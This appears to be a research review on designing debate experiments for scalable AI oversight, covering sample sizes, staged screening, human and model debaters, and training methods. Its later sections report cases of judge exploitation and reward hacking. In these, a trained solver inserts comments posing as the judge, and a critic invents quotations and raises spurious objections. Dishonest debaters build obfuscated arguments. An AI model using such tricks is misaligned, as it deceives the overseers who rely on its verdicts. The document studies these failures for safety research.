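| Between all cells | 400 | 1,536 | 1,936 |

Some evidence suggests that debaters' skills carry over between judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that strong debaters still raised judge accuracy when a model other than the judge had selected their arguments. But this doesn't show that they lie to the new judge as well as debaters who had practised on it would. If they lie less well, the new judge will look better than it is.

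An experimenter can test whether debaters' skills carry over from one judge to another by preparing new debaters for one of the cells that would otherwise borrow them. If the judge is clearly less accurate against the new liars than against the borrowed ones, the borrowed ones were too weak. In the example, this test takes 400 hours of practice and 128 hours for a second round of judging. If the skills do carry over, sharing debaters between judges would still save 1,872 hours after the time spent on the test.

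### How many debates

The number of verdicts depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. If judge accuracy is really p₁ in one condition and p₂ in the other, the number of independent debates needed in each is about

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance (the power of the test) of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

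Telling 84% from 74% takes about 256 debates per condition, the figure used in the cost example. Telling 77% from 73% takes about 1,830. A four-point difference is realistic, since Arnesen and colleagues gained about that much by training their debaters. At half an hour per verdict, twelve conditions of that size would need 10,980 hours of judging, more than twice the time spent on practice.

Errors in the answer key increase the number of debates needed. If 10% of the answers marked correct are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's verdicts, a judge who is right 84% of the time will appear right 77.2% of the time, and one who is right 74% of the time will appear right 69.2% of the time. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, so detecting it takes about 477 debates per condition instead of 256.

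The formula also assumes that every debate is independent of the others, which is false when the same people debate repeatedly. Some debaters are better than others, so debates with the same debater tend to turn out alike. If each debater takes part in m debates and the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them is ρ, the required number of debates grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

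With 20 debates per debater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the number of debates needed rises from 256 to about 500, and from 1,830 to about 3,570. For simplicity, this calculation attributes each debate to one debater, say the liar. An experimenter who ignored even this small correlation would run just over half the debates needed.

Adding more debates between the same people soon stops helping. Twenty-five debaters with 20 debates each are enough to tell 84% from 74%. Thirteen debaters would need more than 1,200 debates each, and twelve would not be enough however many debates each had. Similarly, in the simulated lie-detection experiments, hundreds of judges could not make up for having only one sender. If the budget covers either another practised liar or more debates with the existing ones, adding the liar often helps more.

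These figures assume different debaters and different questions in the two conditions. If both conditions use the same questions, an easy question helps both equally, so the comparison is more precise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses the same questions across its conditions. If the judge's two verdicts differ in correctness on 20% of questions and accuracy differs by ten points, about 150 questions, each debated under both conditions, are enough. Using the same debaters in both conditions can also make the comparison more precise, but they may bring habits from one set of rules into the other.

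Human judges raise a similar problem, since what they read in one debate may influence how they judge the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant a single debate. This makes human verdicts expensive, because each one requires a new participant. The team collected 507 verdicts from people, across five experiments, and more than 75,000 from models. With 100 people in each of two separate groups and accuracy near 50%, an experimenter could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The model verdicts all concern the same hundred pairs of statements, so they are better evidence of how models judge those pairs than of how they would judge others.

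Testing more cells also raises the chance of a false positive. In the example, comparing the two rule sets separately for each task and judge gives six comparisons. If the rules made no difference anywhere and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by six, which raises the number of debates needed per cell from 256 to about 396. Deciding in advance which comparisons matter requires fewer debates.

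### Testing in stages

Few experimenters have the resources to run all twelve cells at full size. They can first screen the designs cheaply with model judges, then train debaters only for the designs that pass, and bring in human judges at the end. If three of the twelve cells pass, preparation and judging take 1,584 hours instead of 6,336, plus the time spent on screening.

Best-of-N can replace training for the screening. It draws N arguments from a model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive. The research group Arcadia Alignment has used it to compare debate rules on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, and a weaker model scored the exchanges. The researchers then worked backwards, giving more weight to the most damaging critiques of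 each solution and to the solutions that best survived them. This let them vary how hard each side was trying without generating anything new.

This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly $500 per question, plus $3 for the judge. Each extra round multiplies the number of calls, and so the cost. About 50,000 of the calls were for rebuttals, so stopping after the critiques would take only about 2,550.

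The method can expose a bad design quickly. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Arcadia Alignment calls success at this stage "necessary but not sufficient" for training to work.

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model already produces. If one argument in a thousand contains a trick that fools the judge, a sample of ten will include it about 1% of the time, and a sample of fifty about 5% of the time. Training could teach a debater to use the trick in every debate. Arcadia Alignment also had the debaters write without private reasoning, to save money, and used judges that gave their verdict in a single token without reasoning first. Both choices make the screening less like the training it is meant to predict.

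Screening can also eliminate a useful round of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no measurable loss when debaters with no debate training skipped their rebuttals, so an experimenter might reasonably drop that round to save money. But for the trained debaters of Kenton and colleagues, the extra round made up for a weaker judge. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Whether the round is worth its cost seems to depend on the task and on how much the debaters have been trained to win.

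Another risk of using model judges is that a design that helps people may not help models. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of human judges did best with weighted voting, in which some votes count more than others. It raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining judges significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models. An experimenter who had screened these designs with model judges would probably have rejected weighted voting.

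Training only the designs that survive screening saves the most money, but it can hide how the parts of a design interact. A rule that looks useless on an easy task may be essential on a hard one. Irving and Askell similarly worried that splitting their criteria across many small experiments might not reveal how the criteria interact. Screening each set of rules on at least two quite different tasks reduces this danger.

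Using human judges last saves the most expensive verdicts for the best designs. But by then the debaters will have trained against a stand-in judge, and may not have learned to exploit the mistakes that people make. High accuracy at this stage could again mean that the debaters lie badly, so it is worth reserving some of the budget to prepare them further against human judges.

One rejected design, chosen at random, is also worth putting through full training and judging, which requires 528 hours in the example. If it does better than the designs that passed screening, the screening has probably discarded other good designs too.

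## Finding and preparing human debaters

A human debate experiment needs people who can argue convincingly for an answer they know to be false, and who are willing to do it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell warned that human debaters may do badly "either out of inclination or ability". The results alone won't show which is the cause, because reluctant liars and unskilled liars both lose to the honest side. The difference matters for training, since practice should help people who lack the skill but may do little for those who would rather not lie.

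### Reluctance to lie

Economists have measured how much money people will give up to avoid lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid in proportion to it. The experimenter can't tell whether any one participant lied, but knows what a group of honest people would report on average.

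More than 44,000 people in 47 countries took part. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the die paid a dollar per spot, honest people would earn $3.50 on average and people who always claimed a six would earn $6. The participants averaged the equivalent of about $4.10.

Larger sums hardly changed this. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar at stake changed the share of the possible gain that people took by at most half a percentage point. People who made the same kind of report many times claimed less. Neither bigger prizes nor more repetition, the obvious ways to get better lies out of a debater, worked in these experiments.

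In new experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues tested possible reasons for this honesty. The explanations consistent with the results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. For example, people exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true outcome, even though the procedure protected their anonymity.

The experimenter tells debaters to lie, whereas nobody in the economists' experiments was told to. If the judge knows this, a lie isn't evidence about the debater's character, so debaters should care much less about being seen as honest, though they may still want to be honest. So we can't use the economists' figures to estimate how many debaters would hold back from lying, but the figures are a good reason not to rely on prize money. It would be cheaper to explain why the experiment needs good lies, assign the false answers at random, and let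 anyone who dislikes the role serve as a judge instead.

Reluctance to lie can also be hard to spot in a transcript. A debater who defends a false answer with only true statements, by quoting selectively, may be using the best tactic available or may be avoiding an outright lie that would have won. Asking debaters afterwards which lies they considered and rejected would help distinguish the two cases.

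### Experts with no practice at lying

People who can lie well are hardest to find when the task requires experts. Irving and Askell wrote that, except perhaps in law, politics and philosophy, experts may be skilled only in trying to tell the truth and have no training in building a consistent false account.

One of the informal expert debates at OpenAI shows how much work such an account takes. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. Both debaters knew the subject and agreed privately that the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The liar claimed it grows only as the square of that number and credited Shor's algorithm, a real quantum algorithm for a different problem.

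The liar then had to describe how the algorithm worked, and said it would start with every bit at zero, let the bits drift slowly into other states and keep checking whether the circuit's output was true. The honest debater asked for the exact operation that made the bits drift. The liar gave one that subtracted a small amount from one amplitude (a number whose square gives the probability of a state) and added it to another. The honest debater used the one permitted Wikipedia citation to show that probabilities must always sum to one, a rule this operation broke. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would correct the total. The honest debater answered that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its length limit.

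Everyone who judged this debate picked the honest side. The lie may have been indefensible, or the liar may have lost because they improvised an operation that broke a basic law and then had to patch it. Someone with a week to prepare might have invented an algorithm whose flaw took far longer to explain. The liar in the earlier debate convinced the layperson who was present, so these trials don't establish that experts lie badly, but they suggest giving the dishonest side time to prepare a detailed false account.

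Irving and Askell suggested widening the search for debaters by counting knowledge of a sport or hobby as expertise. Researchers could also recruit people who already argue well and teach them the subject. Competitive debaters are an obvious choice, because they have to defend whichever side they are assigned in tournaments.

But being assigned a side at a tournament isn't quite like being told to lie. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Shortly before speaking, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their assigned side, and more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms. The more experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but just as overconfident in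 their side.

Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side received higher scores. If believing a position helps people argue for it, liars in a debate experiment are at a disadvantage, because they know the true answer and can't easily make themselves believe otherwise. Years of tournament experience might not remove this disadvantage. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and these debaters may simply have known more arguments for their side.

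### Practised liars and obfuscated arguments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a group at OpenAI made its debates harder to judge in the second half of 2019 by searching for ways to defeat its own rules. Debaters, some of them paid contractors, argued about short but confusing physics problems. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The group wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

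The group originally planned to show transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with baselines. The workers rushed, so the group switched to capable, motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. These debates still didn't work reliably. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the discussion. Honest debaters often couldn't keep them on the weak part of their argument.

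The group then made the debates more structured. Each debater had to break an argument into a few short claims, the opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. To be cautious, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which one.

The liars then began to exploit ambiguous words. One claimed that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. The liar could defend whichever step the opponent challenged by using the meaning that made it true, then switch meanings to defend the other. Opponents' attempts to explain the switch within a small character limit often failed.

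The next change was cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which hadn't seen what came afterwards. A liar who had changed the meaning of "iceberg" would then contradict the earlier copy. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters approximated this by returning to the earlier point when an opponent's answer was surprising. The opponent committed to an answer there, and the two replayed the rest of the debate. This works only if the liar cooperates in good faith, which is hard to expect of someone who is supposed to win by any means.

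Cross-examination seemed to help, but it didn't stop obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the wrong step. If one step in a hundred is wrong, an opponent who challenges a step at random will find the error one time in a hundred. Under the group's rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so the liar will almost always win.

Barnes and Christiano later wrote a separate post about this problem, *Debate update*. They credit several people who took part in many debates and helped think through the problems. The main finding, as given in BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, *Debate Update*, is that dishonest debaters could often create such arguments and the researchers had no fix.

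A rule against long arguments would also defeat honest debaters, since some true conclusions need many steps. A judge who can't tell a sound long argument from an unsound one will either reject some true answers or accept some false ones. The physics debates don't show how often this happens on other tasks, because the group was looking for failures, not estimating how common they are. But persistent liars found another strategy after each change of rules, and testing only their first few lies would have made the rules seem much safer than they were.

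### One and two turns

The next experiments, the one- and two-turn debates of Parrish and colleagues (2022), gave debaters much less room to argue and did not significantly help judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gives two reasons why these debates may have failed, besides the judge's inability to ask questions.

The debaters argued for an assigned answer but faced at most one refutation, so they had few chances to use whatever skill they had, and those who lied had little reason to fear being caught. The honest debaters' arguments may also have been less informative, because nobody was going to press them for details.

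The other concerns the judges, who could look at the text themselves for 90 seconds. They may have learned more by skimming than from the short arguments, and so largely ignored the debaters. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether a judge who had to rely on the debaters would find the truth.

### The New York University experiment

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University between February and August 2023. They recruited 19 people, each of whom could serve as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years.

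The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. This made recruitment easier, because anyone can become an expert on a story by reading it. The researchers could choose debaters for their skill in arguing instead of looking for physicists who were also good at lying.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so the liar couldn't tailor a lie to the honest debater's account. They then took turns, with up to 750 characters each, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions. The judge also gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. A consultant had twice the space, so judges could see the same amount of argument per round in both conditions.

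Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software showed the judge neither speech until both debaters had finished. It also hid participants' identities until they had filled in a feedback form. But the same small group debated and judged one another for months, so a judge might still recognise a debater's writing, and also that person's habits when lying. The form asked participants whether they could guess who else had taken part.

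The participants also learned from experience, since they saw the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. In these meetings, judges learned to request quotations from randomly chosen parts of the story. Dishonest consultants learned to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or to appear cooperative when a judge grew suspicious. Michael and colleagues wanted to get as close as possible to a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only their own strategy.

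### Scores that reward a good lie

The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and three leaderboards ranked participants as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Because the two debating roles had separate rankings, debaters couldn't make up for half-hearted lying by winning more often when they argued honestly, but the rankings couldn't show whether the whole group was holding back.

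If the judge ended with probability p on a debater's answer, that debater scored

$$S = \log_2 p$$

The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge placed on the true answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule gives judges their best average score when they report what they believe. The small penalty discourages them from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

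The rule encourages a losing debater to keep trying, because raising p from 1% to 2% gains as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. But it also rewards caution. A liar who leaves every judge 40% convinced loses every debate and scores −1.32 on average. Another, who leaves half of the judges 80% convinced and the other half 5% convinced, wins half the debates but has a lower average score of −2.32.

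Judge accuracy depends on which answer the judge finds more likely, so the second liar reduces it more, but the leaderboard would rank them lower. There is no direct evidence that debaters at New York University avoided risks for this reason. Still, an experimenter who wants to find out how far a liar can lower judge accuracy should probably rank liars by debates won and use the logarithmic score only for judges.

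### Strong experts and weak ones

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions: 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies, 87 debates between copies of GPT-4, and 76 consultancies with GPT-4. People judged all of them, and the table shows how often the judges were right.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | −2 points |

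Adding an opponent showed no benefit when GPT-4 did the arguing, but when skilled people took the same roles, debate was significantly better than consultancy (p = .04). Debates also took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancy. The researchers estimated that accuracy could reach only about 92.5%, because some questions had disputable answers.

GPT-4 fell short in the consultancies. It persuaded judges 74% of the time when it argued for the true answer, but only 13% of the time when it argued for the false one. The consultancy formula therefore gives an accuracy of ½ + ½(0.74 − 0.13), or about 80%, which matches the measured figure. Dishonest human consultants persuaded their judges 40% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, so honest ones must have persuaded them about 88% of the time, if there were equal numbers of each.

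People were more persuasive than GPT-4 by about 14 points when telling the truth and 27 when lying, which is why better experts made consultancy less accurate. In a debate, the opponent can supply the evidence that a dishonest consultant leaves out.

For example, in one story from the experiment, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. The false answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and the dishonest debater supported it with real quotations from the sale. The judge's confidence in the true answer fell from 50% to 30% after the opening statements, then recovered to 60% once the honest debater had answered the judge's questions. It rose to 99% after the honest debater quoted later passages in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car so that they take the blame for his scheme. In a consultancy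 on the same question, another judge heard only the case for the false answer and got it wrong. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but in 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge likewise couldn't get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

GPT-4 may have lied badly for either of Irving and Askell's reasons. Michael and colleagues suggested that its training to be helpful and honest was partly responsible, which would be something like reluctance. They also thought they might not have refined its instructions enough to bring out its full ability. GPT-4 was also repetitive, with 35% of the material it quoted in debates having already appeared, compared with 3% for people. Judges learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, because a copy of GPT-4 defending the wrong answer might reveal the right one.

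Stronger experts may not have changed the result. The gain from debate was 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points if every session is treated as independent, so chance could easily explain it. GPT-4 was fairly clearly the worse liar. Judges were right 60% of the time against dishonest human consultants and 87% of the time against dishonest GPT-4, a gap of about three standard errors if half of the consultancies were dishonest. It is less certain that GPT-4's weaker lying is why debate didn't help.

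### What the human liars may have missed

The conditions also differed in when they ran and who took part. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023 and the GPT-4 sessions in July, and the participants changed over the months. Participants already had plenty of experience with human debates while they were still learning to handle consultants, which may have made debate look better. After adjustment for differences between judges, the gap between human debate and human consultancy remained significant, but only barely (p = .0487).

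That adjustment didn't account for differences between debaters. If the people who lied in the consultancies were better liars than those who lied in the debates, debate would seem to help more than it does. An experimenter can avoid this by running all conditions at the same time and giving each debater an equal share of every role.

Michael and colleagues also examined the debates that judges got wrong, of which there were about two dozen. In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In a third, the judge stopped after a single round or right after changing sides, before anyone could respond. More skilled honest debaters and more patient judges could prevent many of these mistakes, so the researchers expected that accuracy might rise further.

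This analysis can find only the honest debater's missed opportunities. When the judge is wrong, the researchers can reread the story and find the quotation that the honest debater should have used. They have no similar way to find a lie that would have fooled a judge who was right. They would have to invent the lie, then guess whether the honest debater could have answered it and whether the judge would have believed it. The liar may have missed many opportunities in the 130 or so debates that judges got right.

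The researchers acknowledged that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never discovered or gave up on too soon, in which case some of the 84% reflects mistakes by the liars. Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in their debates, but that is only mildly reassuring, because debaters could settle most questions by quoting a small part of a short story, which leaves little room for a hundred-step argument. The group also hadn't spent months trying to break the rules, as the one at OpenAI had.

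An experimenter working with people could borrow that approach by paying a few debaters whose only job is to find lies that beat the current judges, with a bonus for each new kind that works. The other debaters could then learn those lies before the measured debates begin. Nineteen people working part-time will still explore only a small fraction of the possible arguments. Michael and colleagues thought that a thorough search might become practical only once AI systems could debate well.

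## Training and selecting model debaters

A language model can write thousands of arguments overnight, far more than a group of human debaters could. It is harder to get the model to produce arguments that win. Experimenters have five main ways to do this, listed here from least to most resource-intensive: prompting, best-of-N, critique and refinement, preference training, and reinforcement learning. Only the last two change the model itself.

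### Prompting, selection and refinement

A prompted debater receives the question, an assigned answer, the rules and an instruction to make the strongest case it can. Carro and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 this way, with a limit of 100 words per turn. The judge's verdicts do not affect what such a debater writes, so the instruction is the only pressure on the liar to be persuasive. An experimenter who rewrites the prompt after reading lost debates adds a little more pressure, and should revise the liar's prompt at least as often as the honest debater's.

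Best-of-N adds some pressure to persuade, because the debater submits only the argument that the scoring model rates highest. On average, that argument scores above a fraction N/(N + 1) of the arguments the debater would produce. This puts it at the 80th percentile when N is 4, the 94th when N is 16 and the 97th when N is 32, so each doubling adds less than the one before. Giving both sides the same N doesn't make them equally strong, because if a debater argues weakly for false answers, the best of its 16 attempts may still be weak.

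The scoring model also needs a prediction of what the opponent will say. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan, who worked on debate at Anthropic, scored each argument against a placeholder that just stated the other answer. He found that this worked quite well, but his debaters never saw each other's arguments. Where debaters can reply, the shortcut may select the wrong lies. Suppose one lie leaves the judge 90% convinced when nobody answers it and 30% convinced after a good reply, while for another lie the figures are 70% and 50%. Scoring against the placeholder would select the first lie, although the second would do better in a debate. Arcadia Alignment avoided this problem by scoring every solution against many critiques, which is why its method takes so much compute.

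In critique and refinement, the debater drafts an argument, a critic lists its weak points, and the debater rewrites it. The critic can be the same model with a different prompt. The new version replaces the old one if a scoring model rates it more persuasive. This can produce arguments that the model would almost never write on the first attempt. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used both this method and best-of-N. A critic that favors accuracy may advise the dishonest debater to drop its false claim, so the choice of which version to keep should depend on the persuasiveness score.

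### Preference training on self-play

Selection and refinement must be repeated in every debate, whereas training changes the model so that it writes more persuasive arguments at the first attempt. Preference training uses pairs of arguments for the same answer. It makes the model more likely to write the argument that the judge found more persuasive and less likely to write the other, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

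In an early report, NYU's Alignment Research Group produced debaters of varying skill for one-turn debates by combining this method with best-of-N and using different models and training transcripts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* extended the work to two-turn debates, again on QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, of which 564 came from the human debaters at New York University and the rest from GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-32 sampling. The judge was also GPT-4 Turbo, trained on human verdicts from 1,611 debates and consultancies. Before this training, the judge was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

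The researchers collected preferences using what they call branching rollouts. They picked one side as the target and had it write two opening speeches, while its opponent wrote one. The target then wrote two closing speeches for each opening, which made four complete debates for the judge to score. A closing speech's score was the judge's confidence in the target's answer at the end of that debate, and an opening speech's score was the average over its two debates. If one opening led to scores of 60% and 50%, and the other to 40% and 30%, the openings scored 55% and 35%. Each branching debate gave one pair of openings and two pairs of closings.

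Let C₀ and C₁ be the scores of two speeches, y₀ and y₁. The researchers turned the difference into a target probability of preferring y₀:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(7(C_0 - C_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

They then trained the model to match this target with its own implied preference:

$$P_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\left(0.5\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right]\right)$$

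Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model does. If the two preferences matched exactly, a 20-point difference in score would multiply the odds of writing y₀ rather than y₁ by about 16, and a five-point difference would double them. The standard method, direct preference optimisation, uses only which speech did better, not the size of the difference.

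This is useful for training liars, because a debater that loses with both speeches can still learn from the speech that lost by less. The researchers also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence, much like the score on the human debaters' leaderboards. The resulting model won only 41% of its debates against the model they had trained on confidence itself.

Training took two rounds, and each added 7,512 pairs from two branching debates per question on 1,252 questions. The pairs covered both sides, so about half taught the model to argue for false answers. For the second round, the researchers combined the old and new pairs and restarted training from the model that had only imitated speeches.

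That starting model won 31% of its debates against other saved versions, and the fully trained one won 67%. The trained model won 82.5% of debates between the two. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant also made it more persuasive but had no clear effect on judge accuracy. The table gives accuracy across the saved versions.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
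|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from seeing a case for each answer. Consultants, unlike debaters, never read each other's arguments and so couldn't reply to them, yet the last two rows differ by only two points. Even that difference may not come from the replies, because the researchers had trained the debaters for debate and the consultants for consultancy. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. Refutation seems to have had very little effect, so the experiment is a poor test of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

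The four-point rise is hard to interpret for another reason. It means training helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. The truth may give a debater more evidence to use, and the trained debaters did quote 96% more words from the story. But training may also have been worse at teaching the model to lie than to argue honestly, and a win rate that combines both roles can't show which is right.

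### Reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the model debates and receives a reward based on the verdict. Training then shifts it slightly toward whatever earned more reward, and it debates again. Because the updated model writes new arguments, it can build on a trick it first used by accident. If the rules require a debater to argue for the false answer, this puts more pressure on the dishonest side to win than methods that use less compute do.

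Radhakrishnan trained debaters built from Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument about a hidden text, and its reward was the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the score for the other. Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling improved them further, but judge accuracy was not strongly related to their skill. When he also trained the judge on the correct answers, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

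Kenton and colleagues used much stronger models in their August 2026 experiment. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on competition-style mathematics, played both solver and critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge could solve 66.7% of new problems by itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

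The researchers kept a debate fixed up to a randomly chosen turn, generated several alternatives for that turn, and continued the debate to the end from each one to see which arguments scored higher. They compared debate with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the answer key. The table shows how many new problems the solver got right at its best, not judge accuracy.

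| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic and fell without one, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. They also warn that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peak accuracy is, because the analysis treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

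Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to pose as the judge, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

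The critic found other ways to exploit the judge. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording, such as whether a number had to be real. It learned the same behaviour whether it was prompted to put the truth before winning or to make the strongest case against the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its answer to fifty words, the critic regularly invented quotations, which easily fooled the judge.

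These rules give the critic more practice at lying than they give the solver. The critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution, so once the solver is right three-quarters of the time, the critic has to attack a correct solution in about three-quarters of debates. But nobody assigns the solver a false answer, so its false claims begin as mistakes. The experiment therefore shows more about how well the judge resists a dishonest critic than about how well it would handle a carefully constructed false solution.

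The honest side may have been weak too. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to do this slowly, although in another version of the test it learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from.

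Tricks that fool the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill at the task. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, learning to persuade the judge generalized better than learning mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A debater could then learn a trick from a few exploitable questions and use it everywhere. As Arcadia Alignment acknowledges, best-of-N cannot reveal this, because it treats each question separately.

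Other researchers have had similar problems. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou studied misaligned incentives in a related game on long texts. They had designed the game's rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

### Why models can be weak liars

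Developers usually train their models to be honest, so a model that has to defend a false answer may refuse, concede or reveal that it is lying. Before Radhakrishnan started reinforcement learning, one of the main problems he hoped to avoid was models refusing to argue for the wrong answer. In one of Kenton and colleagues' tests, a solver prompted to give wrong answers sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it.

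Although the solver was instructed to be wrong, its accuracy recovered during training to about its usual peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is good news for debate as a training method, but experimenters can't create a dishonest debater through instructions alone, because a debater that is free to choose its answer may learn from the reward to give the correct one.

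A model might also argue less well for a claim it believes is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested this with four models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They discarded questions where rewording changed any model's answer, leaving 145. Each model then argued for both answers, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view.

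The judge's opinions may explain much of this. On a typical question, it chose the same answer in about 85% of debates, whichever debater argued for it. If the debaters shared its opinions, perhaps because developers train such models in similar ways, they would win more often when defending their own views, even if they argued no better. In a separate comparison of individual arguments, which supports this explanation, GPT-5 rated the debaters' arguments against their own views as clearer and more relevant, without knowing what they believed. The researchers suggest instead that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show how the debaters' beliefs affect the judge's accuracy.

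On questions with correct answers, Arnesen and colleagues let an early version of the model, trained only to imitate speeches, choose which answer to defend. It chose the correct one 66% of the time. Judges of later debates were right 82.5% of the time on the questions this version had answered correctly, but only 65.7% of the time on those it had answered incorrectly. Believing the wrong answer may have helped the dishonest debater argue for it, but these questions were probably also harder for the judge.

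Debaters sometimes argue weakly because they can't plan in private. Arcadia Alignment's critics, which had no private reasoning, often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. A lying debater that has to plan in public will reveal its hesitations in the same way, so it should be able to reason privately before it speaks.

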